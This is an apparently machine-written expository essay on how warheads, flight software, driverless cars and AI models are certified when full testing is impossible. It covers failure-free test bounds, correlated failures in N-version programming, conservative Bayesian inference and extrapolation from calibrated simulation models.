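# Certifying systems that cannot be fully tested

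## What it means to certify a system that cannot be fully tested

The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead in 1992, but its officials still certify every year that the warheads in its stockpile are safe and reliable. The latest certification covers 2025–2026, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025) reports that engineers take at least one weapon of every type through a plant in Texas each year to inspect and test its components. None of these tests produces a nuclear explosion, so they don't directly test the warhead's main function.

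Certification is a formal statement by a responsible person or body that a system is fit for a stated use. It rests on an assessment of the evidence, and for many systems that evidence falls far short of testing under every condition of use. Aviation authorities certify aircraft whose flight software nobody has run on every possible input. Driverless cars carry passengers through situations that no test driver ever met. Developers release AI models to the public after trying a tiny fraction of the requests people will make. Such a release decision often involves no legal certificate, but whoever makes it has to reason in the same way as the officials who certify warheads.

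Miller (2025), a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, points out in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that even before nuclear testing ended, nobody tested warheads in a statistically meaningful way. With very few exceptions, nobody exploded a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way the military meant to use it. Miller describes certification even then as a statement of confidence by technical experts, who weighed nuclear tests along with everything else they knew.

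### Why full testing may be impossible

In some cases law, policy or ethics forbids the test, or the test destroys the item. Both problems apply to warheads. Exploding a warhead destroys it, so the test can provide evidence only about others like it. US policy also rules out explosive tests. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a moratorium that the country has observed since 1992 because it keeps concluding that it does not need them. The moratorium could end, since President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, but in March 2026 officials were still working out what the order meant, Navy Times reported. In August the UN's disarmament chief was still warning against any new test, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Tests of driverless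 cars and AI models are limited in a milder way. Engineers can send a car towards a dummy but not towards a child, and a developer cannot let a model attack a working power grid to find out whether it would. Flight software is the exception, since engineers can run it on a bench as often as they like.

Even a permitted test may be hopeless if the failures that matter are very rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, or one in a billion hours. The rule leaves out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini think is unreasonable when engineers put numbers on every other risk. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years flies roughly 10⁸ hours, so at that rate the expected number of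 such failures is 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1. This means about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe over the life of the fleet, from one critical system among many on board. Yet a single copy of the system, running continuously, would need some 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. In data from some large computer systems that the paper cites, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Driverless cars pose a similar problem, because fatal crashes are common enough to matter across a whole country but too rare for a small test fleet to provide much evidence about them.

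The number of possible conditions also makes full testing impractical. A small routine that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Flight software takes many more than two inputs, and its behaviour also depends on earlier ones. A driverless car meets more combinations of light, weather, road layout and human behaviour than anyone can list. For a language model, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word prompts. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to test. Warheads have fewer inputs, but they too must work across a range of temperatures, ages, accelerations and radiation environments.

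Finally, the system may change after the test. The plutonium in a warhead decays, which slowly damages the metal's structure. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a study by a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that the metal's properties change gradually with age, but not enough to call present performance into question. The laboratories also replace other parts as they wear out, so the weapon in the bunker is not quite the same as the one that was tested. Software does not decay, but repairs change it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so a program may be less reliable after a fix than before. Each update to a driverless car carries the same risk.

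AI models may be the hardest case. In traditional engineering, a safety justification mostly remains valid until the next design change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this is not true of AI systems, because their risks shift with fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and scaffolding (the surrounding software that gives a model tools and instructions). Many organisations also build their applications on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so they cannot freeze the version they assessed.

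### From tested conditions to use

The tested conditions of a system are the inputs, environments and states in which somebody has actually tried it. Its deployment conditions are those it may meet in use. A certifier has evidence about the former and must make a statement about the latter. The reasoning nearly always has the same form:

- Test result: in the tested conditions, the system behaved acceptably.
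- Linking assumption: the deployment conditions differ from the tested ones only in ways that do not matter, or that matter by a known amount.
- Claim about use: the system will behave acceptably in the deployment conditions, with some stated confidence.

For a warhead, the test result might be a successful explosion under the Nevada desert in 1985. The linking assumption would be that forty years of ageing and some replacement parts have not changed the outcome, and the claim would be that the weapon would work today. For an autopilot, the test result might be 10,000 hours of simulated flight without an error, and the linking assumption would be that the simulated flights match real ones in every respect that the program responds to.

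Most of the risk lies in the linking assumption, because the tests themselves cannot establish it. John Hopkins and David Sharp, who criticize relying on stewardship without nuclear tests, make this point in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Even in the testing era, they write, designers always had to extrapolate from a limited set of tested conditions to the full set of deployment conditions, which was ultimately a matter of scientific judgement. Test explosions showed whether that judgement was good.

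Software engineers meet the same difficulty when they quantify reliability. A program's failure rate depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in service. When they wrote, they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from measurements made in another.

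How far a conclusion goes beyond the test evidence depends partly on where the untested condition lies. Interpolation means inferring behaviour between tested conditions, and extrapolation means inferring it beyond them. An engineer who has loaded a beam with 10 and 20 kilonewtons interpolates when predicting its behaviour at 15, and extrapolates when predicting it at 60. Weapon designers interpolated where they could. Hopkins and Sharp recall that designers calibrated their simulations, adjusting the parameters until the output came close to nuclear test data, and then used the simulations to explore designs between the tested ones.

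With one variable the distinction is easy to draw. With many it blurs, because a condition can fall inside the tested range of each variable and still be unlike anything in the record. Suppose that engineers have tested a component hot and still, and also cold and vibrating. Neither test covers hot and vibrating. This is a practical worry: Sandia has built a machine that applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock together, and its director told Sandia Lab News that hardware reacts differently when the stresses come all at once. Ten variables with only a high and a low setting each already give 1,024 combinations. For warhead simulations, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* finds no clear way to assess how close a new problem lies to past experiments, and concludes that any such assessment must lean heavily on expert judgement. (QMU, or quantification of margins and uncertainties,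 is the weapons laboratories' framework for comparing a weapon's distance from failure with the uncertainty about that distance.)

### The continuity assumption

Interpolation and modest extrapolation both lean on the continuity assumption, which holds that a small change in conditions produces only a small change in behaviour. A certifier needs a stronger version of it than a mathematician would. In mathematics, continuity guarantees that *some* sufficiently small change will have a small effect, without any indication of how small it must be. A certifier needs a number. Write R(x) for the system's performance under condition x, and suppose that R never changes faster than some known rate L. Then a test at x₀ limits what can happen nearby:

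|R(x) − R(x₀)| ≤ L × |x − x₀|

One test covers a wide neighbourhood when L is small and almost nothing when L is large. Without knowing L, nobody can tell how much the test covers.

The sag of a steel beam is easy to predict. A beam of length l, resting on supports at both ends, sags in the middle under a central load F by F·l³/(48EI), where E measures the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The rate L is l³/(48EI), which an engineer can calculate before loading anything. The sag at 15 kilonewtons is halfway between the sags at 10 and 20. Under a heavy enough load, steel bends permanently and the sag is no longer proportional to the load, so the formula's prediction for 60 kilonewtons may be badly wrong. But engineers know roughly at what load this happens and keep well below it. This is a large part of why people accept bridges that nobody has loaded to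 the point of collapse. Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing, concedes in a passage quoted by Miller that builders of dams and bridges do not test the finished structure to destruction, but he adds that they often test scale models that way and design conservatively.

Software that passes its tests can still fail at inputs beyond or between the tested values. A 16-bit signed integer can hold values up to 32,767. Add one more and, in many programs, the stored value becomes −32,768. Successful tests at 10,000 and 30,000 do not reveal this. Similarly, a program that divides by x − 500 works at 499 and 501 but breaks at 500. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software at all. A mechanical part tends to fail when some identifiable stress grows too great, so an engineer can measure the stress and keep it low.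 A program instead fails on a specific, non-obvious combination of events, with no measurable warning beforehand. Plenty of software does behave smoothly over most of its range, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell where the jumps are.

Warheads fall somewhere between the beam and the program because of how they are built. Most US weapons have two stages. The primary contains a hollow shell, or pit, typically of plutonium, surrounded by high explosive. The explosive crushes the pit and sets off a fission chain reaction, which hydrogen gas inside the pit can boost. Energy from the primary then compresses and ignites the secondary, where fusion takes place and a large weapon gets most of its explosive energy, or yield. If the primary's yield is too low, the secondary will not ignite and the weapon will fail (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues, 1998, *Signatures of Aging*). A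 small loss of primary yield therefore hardly affects a weapon whose primary is well above the minimum, but it can eliminate nearly all the yield of a weapon whose primary is close to it. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, call the steep region around this threshold a "cliff" and compare it to the spark in a petrol engine, which ignites the fuel only above a certain energy, beyond which its exact strength scarcely matters.

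Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of the moratorium is about whether an old warhead is close to such a cliff. Hopkins and Sharp see no guarantee that small changes in a weapon will have small effects, since its behaviour is strongly nonlinear and several minor changes may add up or reinforce one another. Miller replies that the laboratories measure many of the changes directly or study them in scaled experiments, then compare the resulting uncertainty with the distance to failure, and that they have judged the risk minimal in every case so far. Both can be right about the physics, but it remains unsettled how well anyone can know the distance to failure without an explosion.

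AI models show why mathematical continuity guarantees so little. Most neural networks compute a continuous function of the numbers inside them, but their users supply words, and there is no arbitrarily small step from one word to another. It is also usually impossible to give a useful value of L for a large model, so a good answer to one prompt is only weak evidence that the model will answer a slightly reworded prompt well. Lee and colleagues add that some unexpected behaviours, such as obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in the input, emerge only in tests that resemble deployment.

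### What certifiers use instead

Test results alone cannot justify the linking assumption, so certifiers look for other support. For warheads, Miller lists computer simulations, non-nuclear tests, sufficient design margins (the distance between a system's expected operating point and the point at which it fails), comparison with data from past nuclear explosions, and extensive peer review. The non-nuclear tests include accelerated ageing of materials and partial experiments, which compress plutonium without causing a self-sustaining chain reaction. For flight software and driverless cars, certifiers use long runs of failure-free testing and, once the systems are in service, operating records. AI developers rely on evaluations, in which they give a model prepared tasks and watch for dangerous abilities or behaviour. All of this evidence can be checked against past cases in which engineers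 extrapolated and were wrong. Experts then have to weigh the evidence as a whole, sometimes in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

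## How much failure-free testing can prove

Littlewood and Strigini rule out continuity assumptions for software, but random testing does not need them. If testers draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, the tests are a fair sample of the deployment conditions. Ordinary statistics then applies, as it does in an opinion poll, even if the program's behaviour changes abruptly from one input to the next. This method is difficult because it needs a large sample.

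### The bound for zero failures

Take a system that fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. "95% confidence" means that any system worse than the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of the same length. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that p lies below the bound.

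For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. After T failure-free hours, the failure rate is below 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Meeting a target of one failure per billion hours at that confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running side by side would still need 340 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

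Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour and implies a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. A conventional life test needs at least one failure, and testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it. The average wait would fall to 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000, but Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

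Faster testing saves a lot of time for some systems. If a program receives only one input a day in service, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each output is correct often makes a test slower than real operation.

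### Why debugging records do not shorten the wait

Developers usually test a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and extrapolate it to predict how reliable the program is after the latest repair. In principle, these models use evidence from earlier failures that the zero-failure bound leaves out.

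Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and the fitted curve predicted that each further repair would divide it by about four. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 bugs have been removed. But developers must find each bug before they can remove it, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. That failure would take 340,000 years to appear on average (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even with the generous assumption that the curve holds far beyond the data.

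Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at much lower levels of reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of running, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Their explanation is that frequent faults show up early, while those that remain take longer to find and removing them makes less difference.

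### Why extra versions may fail together

Hardware engineers get very high reliability from mediocre parts by installing several of them. N-version programming applies this idea to software: separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system adopts the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that at one execution a second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour, though testers could check each version with a few million runs. Without independence, they put the hourly probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

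Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

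Individually, six of the 27 versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved both universities, so the programmers did not make these mistakes because they had been taught together.

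The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that the results may not carry over to other applications. They conclude only that the method may improve reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more general reason to expect this, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if the teams work in complete isolation, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of θ's average plus its variance. Suppose θ is 0 on 99% of inputs and 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Each version then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a random input. If failures were independent,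 two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000.

Butler and Finelli argue that a developer cannot show by testing that a particular set of versions fails independently. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. Anyone who then assumes independence will calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a system whose true rate is 10⁻⁵. Experiments can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to see, but confirming it at ultra-high reliability requires the same impossible amount of testing as before.

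Extra versions may still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton showing that several versions can bring a useful gain even when their failures are correlated. Language models have also made versions easier to write, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests twelve models on 224 problems to look for the same kind of shared failure. But a certifier cannot easily include a gain of unknown size in a calculation.

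### What to expect after a clean record

The 3/n bound limits a failure rate, but a certifier may want to know something more direct: given this clean record, how likely is the system to keep working? Littlewood and Strigini answer with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer with no relevant knowledge they give every possible failure rate equal weight. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving a further t hours is then

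t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 1 in 11, and its chance of survival stays at or above 99% for only about the next ten hours. This observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

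Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since developers usually know something about how they built the software. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe the chance is 45.8%. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence was there before the test began.

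That belief needs justification, and a good record with earlier products gives it only limited support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has confirmed the old ones succeeded.

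### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that the assessor can defend. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a single number: the probability P that the software contains no faults that matter for safety. This could rest on a formal proof, stringent inspection or a very simple design. They then show that the worst case puts all the remaining belief, 1 − P, on a single failure probability q. After n failure-free demands (occasions on which the system has to act), the probability of surviving m more is

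[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor picks the q that makes this as small as possible. The worst q lies between the extremes, because software with a large q would almost certainly have failed already, and software with a tiny q would probably survive the future demands too.

Suppose an assessor gives the software a 50% chance of being fault-free and then watches it handle 1,000 demands correctly. The worst q is about 0.00088, or one failure in roughly 1,100 demands. With that q, the formula gives a probability of at least 83% that the system will also handle the next 1,000 demands correctly. The table compares this result with those for an assessor who has no prior knowledge and one who starts at 90%.

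| Further demands, after 1,000 without failure | No prior knowledge | 50% chance of no faults (worst case) | 90% chance of no faults (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The bottom row shows the method's strength and its weakness. Fault-free software never fails, so a prior belief that the software is fault-free supports a claim about any length of service, which no feasible test could do. But over a very long service life, the guarantee is no stronger than that belief was before testing.

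An assessor who won't consider the possibility that software is perfect can instead state a bound on its probability of failure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% sure that the probability of failure on a demand is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst case is a 1% chance that the software always fails, so the expert can safely claim only a failure probability of about 0.0105. Fifty failure-free demands lower this to 0.00057, because they almost rule out very bad software. A thousand lower it to 0.000504. It stays above 0.0005 however long testing continues, because the expert never said how much better than 0.0005 the software might be.

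Conservative assumptions can require much more testing. In Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, an assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. In one example, an assessor who states only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs 46,861. The result still depends on what the assessor states, and Salako and Muhammad accept that this influence will be strong for ultra-high reliability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) have applied the approach to driverless cars, where the choice of prior belief matters for the same reason.

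So the method makes an assessor's reliance on prior belief explicit and limits the damage from a careless choice of prior, but it cannot justify the belief.

### The case for modest claims

None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that some systems have proved very reliable in service, but that it is difficult to know this beforehand. Some engineers conclude that nobody should assign failure probabilities to software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that leaving them out can distort decisions about the rest of the system.

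Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and the backup has a rate of 10⁻². Analysts commonly give the program an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), ten times more often than C. Engineers who trusted the first calculation would work on improving the wrong part. An estimate within a factor of ten would prevent this.

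Ashmore also thinks testing can give useful estimates for some software. A claim of one failure per million demands, at 99% confidence, requires about 4.6 million failure-free tests. Ashmore's test set-up ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. For a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags, the same machine could try all 134 million possible inputs within a day. This does not make testing sufficient for flight control, and Ashmore does not claim that it does. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent requirement is 4.6 million failure-free hours, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

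This favours designs that require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A plant that needs greater reliability must get it from separate safety systems. At the Sizewell B reactor in England, the main protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴). Bishop and colleagues recount that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the new figure on qualitative evidence, and extensive random testing after the plant was licensed supported it with high confidence.

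Littlewood suggests a way to claim higher reliability from such a backup without assuming that the two systems fail independently. Suppose that the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and that the backup is simple enough for experts to give it a 99% chance of being perfect. In the other 1% of cases, assume pessimistically that the backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system is equally likely to fail whether or not the backup is perfect, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. Littlewood finds this assumption more plausible than independent failures because it concerns a fixed property of the backup rather than how both systems respond to the same difficult input. But the 99% is still an expert's judgement, and an error in it directly affects the result.

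Modest claims look like the stronger position where designers can make them sufficient, but this is not always possible. For example, an unstable aircraft that its pilots cannot fly without the computer has no simple hardware system to fall back on.

### Assumptions behind the bounds

These calculations all assume that each type of input is as common in testing as it will be in use. If one real input in 1,000 is of a type that the test generator never produces, and the program always fails on that type, ten million tests without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the true failure probability would be at least 10⁻³. Developers can estimate the right frequencies from service records and from people who know the application, as Ashmore suggests, but a new system has no service record. The trials must also be independent. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures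 from independence can change a conservative estimate significantly.

Testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. If their checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Testers cannot check millions of outputs by hand, so they need an automatic judge, called an oracle. Some developers have proposed running two versions of a program and accepting any answer they agree on. Knight and Leveson's results count against this, because versions that share a mistake may agree on the wrong answer. The problem has grown as computers have become faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that inexpensive simulation has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment now limit confidence more. An oracle derived from a mistaken specification will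 also pass every output that repeats the mistake.

Finally, the system in service must be the one that was tested. When a test reveals a fault and developers repair it, Littlewood advises treating the result as a new program and counting only the failure-free running since the repair. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright, which found that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the repair achieved nothing is more cautious still. If the failure comes early in a test that would otherwise need 4,602 failure-free demands, restarting the count adds only a few demands to the total, while keeping the failure on the record roughly doubles it, to 9,229. Routine updates raise the same difficulty even when nothing has failed. A developer who replaces the software every month and restarts the count each time collects only about 730 hours per machine for each version.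 On a single machine, that supports a claim of no more than one failure in about 240 hours.

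## Computational models and how far beyond their tests they can be trusted

The statistical bounds from failure-free testing can be calculated without knowing how a system works, but they hold only if the test conditions match those of use. Engineers who understand a system's physics can try to predict how it will behave in untested conditions by expressing the physics as equations and solving them on a computer. Whether such a prediction can be trusted depends on how the engineers checked the model and how far the new conditions are from those tested.

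### How a simulation becomes evidence

Engineers first verify the program, which means checking that it solves its equations correctly. A program that computes how beams bend should reproduce the textbook formula for a simple beam before anyone uses it on a complicated one. Most of these programs divide an object into small cells, so engineers also repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller cells to see whether the answer approaches a fixed value. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that verification can give a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

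Engineers usually calibrate the model against known data before validating it. To validate it, they compare its predictions with measurements, preferably ones they did not use for calibration, and judge whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. They then run the model under the conditions of interest. To state the uncertainty, they repeat the run with many parameter values consistent with the data and report the spread of results, with an allowance for errors in the model itself.

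*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these stages with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers verify the program on simplified problems with known solutions. They use the speed of the glacier's surface to calibrate the friction between ice and rock, which nobody can measure directly. They validate the model against a decade of changes in the line where the ice begins to float. Then they predict the glacier's mass in 2100. The processes become more complex and the data scarcer at each stage, and there are no data for 2100.

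### Model discrepancy

Even with the best possible parameters, a model leaves things out. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a widely used way of accounting for this. In its simplest form:

observation = model output at the best parameters + model discrepancy + measurement error

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the test conditions, such as temperature or load, and θ for the parameters. The discrepancy δ(x) is the remaining difference between reality and the model's output. Unlike measurement error, it does not average out over repeated experiments. If analysts leave it out, calibration distorts the parameters to make up for the missing physics. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends including the discrepancy when the differences between the data and the calibrated model form a smooth pattern instead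 of random scatter.

A measurement at one value of x provides information about the discrepancy δ there, but analysts can infer the discrepancy elsewhere only by assuming that the two are related. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, which treats δ as an unknown function whose values at nearby points are strongly correlated. In a common version, the correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/ρ²), where the analyst chooses or estimates the length ρ. The correlation is 0.37 at a distance of ρ, 0.02 at 2ρ, and about 0.0001 at 3ρ. Beyond that, the data have almost no influence on the estimated discrepancy, which returns to the analyst's initial assumption, usually zero. This is a statistical form of the continuity assumption, with ρ setting the size of the neighbourhood that each test covers.

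Even inside the tested range, the data determine only the sum of the model output and the discrepancy δ. For any value of θ, some δ makes that sum match reality perfectly. O'Hagan (2015) points out in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that unlimited observations would therefore show how the system behaves within the range of the data but would not determine θ.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show the consequences with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. In an ideal machine, each unit of effort would produce 0.65 units of work. The real one loses some to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

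truth: y = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

model: y = θx

Suppose engineers have data only for efforts up to 4 and choose θ by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. O'Hagan reports that unlimited data spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 would give θ = 0.565. The table compares this calibrated model with the truth and shows the error of a model that uses the true efficiency, 0.65, but still ignores friction.

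| Effort x | True work | Calibrated model (θ = 0.565) | Error of calibrated model | Error with θ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% | +5% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% | +10% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% | +20% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +13% | +30% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | +74% | +100% |

Within the range of the data, the calibrated model is never wrong by more than about 0.1 units of work, and an engineer with noisy measurements might well accept it. But at an effort of 20, outside that range, it predicts nearly twice the true output. Its prediction rises without limit as effort increases, although the real machine can never produce more than 13 units of work.

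More data from the same range make the engineers more certain of a wrong estimate. With 11 observations, O'Hagan's estimate of θ is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which puts the true value three standard deviations away. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value is more than six standard deviations away. One warning sign is that the estimate depends on the range the data come from. Unlimited data from the original range give 0.565, while unlimited data between 2 and 6 give 0.529.

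Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy term improves interpolation. O'Hagan reports that predictions at an effort of 1.5 are then accurate and improve with more data. The estimate of θ has a much wider, more realistic uncertainty, but it still misses the true value. At an effort of 6, the prediction is acceptable only because its stated uncertainty is wide, and extra data between 0 and 4 do not improve it. Predictions get worse further out, because the estimated discrepancy shrinks toward zero and leaves only the calibrated model.

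Knowledge about the discrepancy that does not come from the data helps. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan specify in the statistical model that friction causes no loss at zero effort and that the loss then grows (δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and the slope is negative at 0.5 and 1.5). They recover the true θ only with realistic information of this kind. But the true θ does not help at high effort without a good estimate of the friction there (see the last column of the table). O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy both inside and outside the range of the data, and calls this "seriously challenging". *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reworks the example, adds that conditions on the slope of the discrepancy are hard to obtain in practice.

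Statisticians are still looking for weaker assumptions that would be enough. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, tested several methods on mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. Heat damages the mirrors' thin layers, so the mirrors reflect less light, but experiments at high temperatures are expensive and can ruin the samples. Li and Xiong calibrated a simple model of the damage on measurements at up to 400 degrees and used it to predict those between 400 and 500. The Kennedy–O'Hagan method had a typical error of 0.030 (the model's maximum reflectance is 0.68), and 98% of the measurements fell inside its 90% prediction intervals. Li and Xiong's own method, which restricts the form the discrepancy can take, reduced the error to 0.011.

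A third method gave sharply defined parameter estimates, but its typical error was 0.113, and none of the measurements fell inside its 90% intervals. A narrow range of uncertainty is therefore no evidence that a model will extrapolate well. The new method's success is encouraging, but by default it assumes that the discrepancy averages zero over chosen parts of the range. One data set, which the researchers had to alter for confidentiality, cannot show how often that assumption holds.

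### Whether a model can be validated at all

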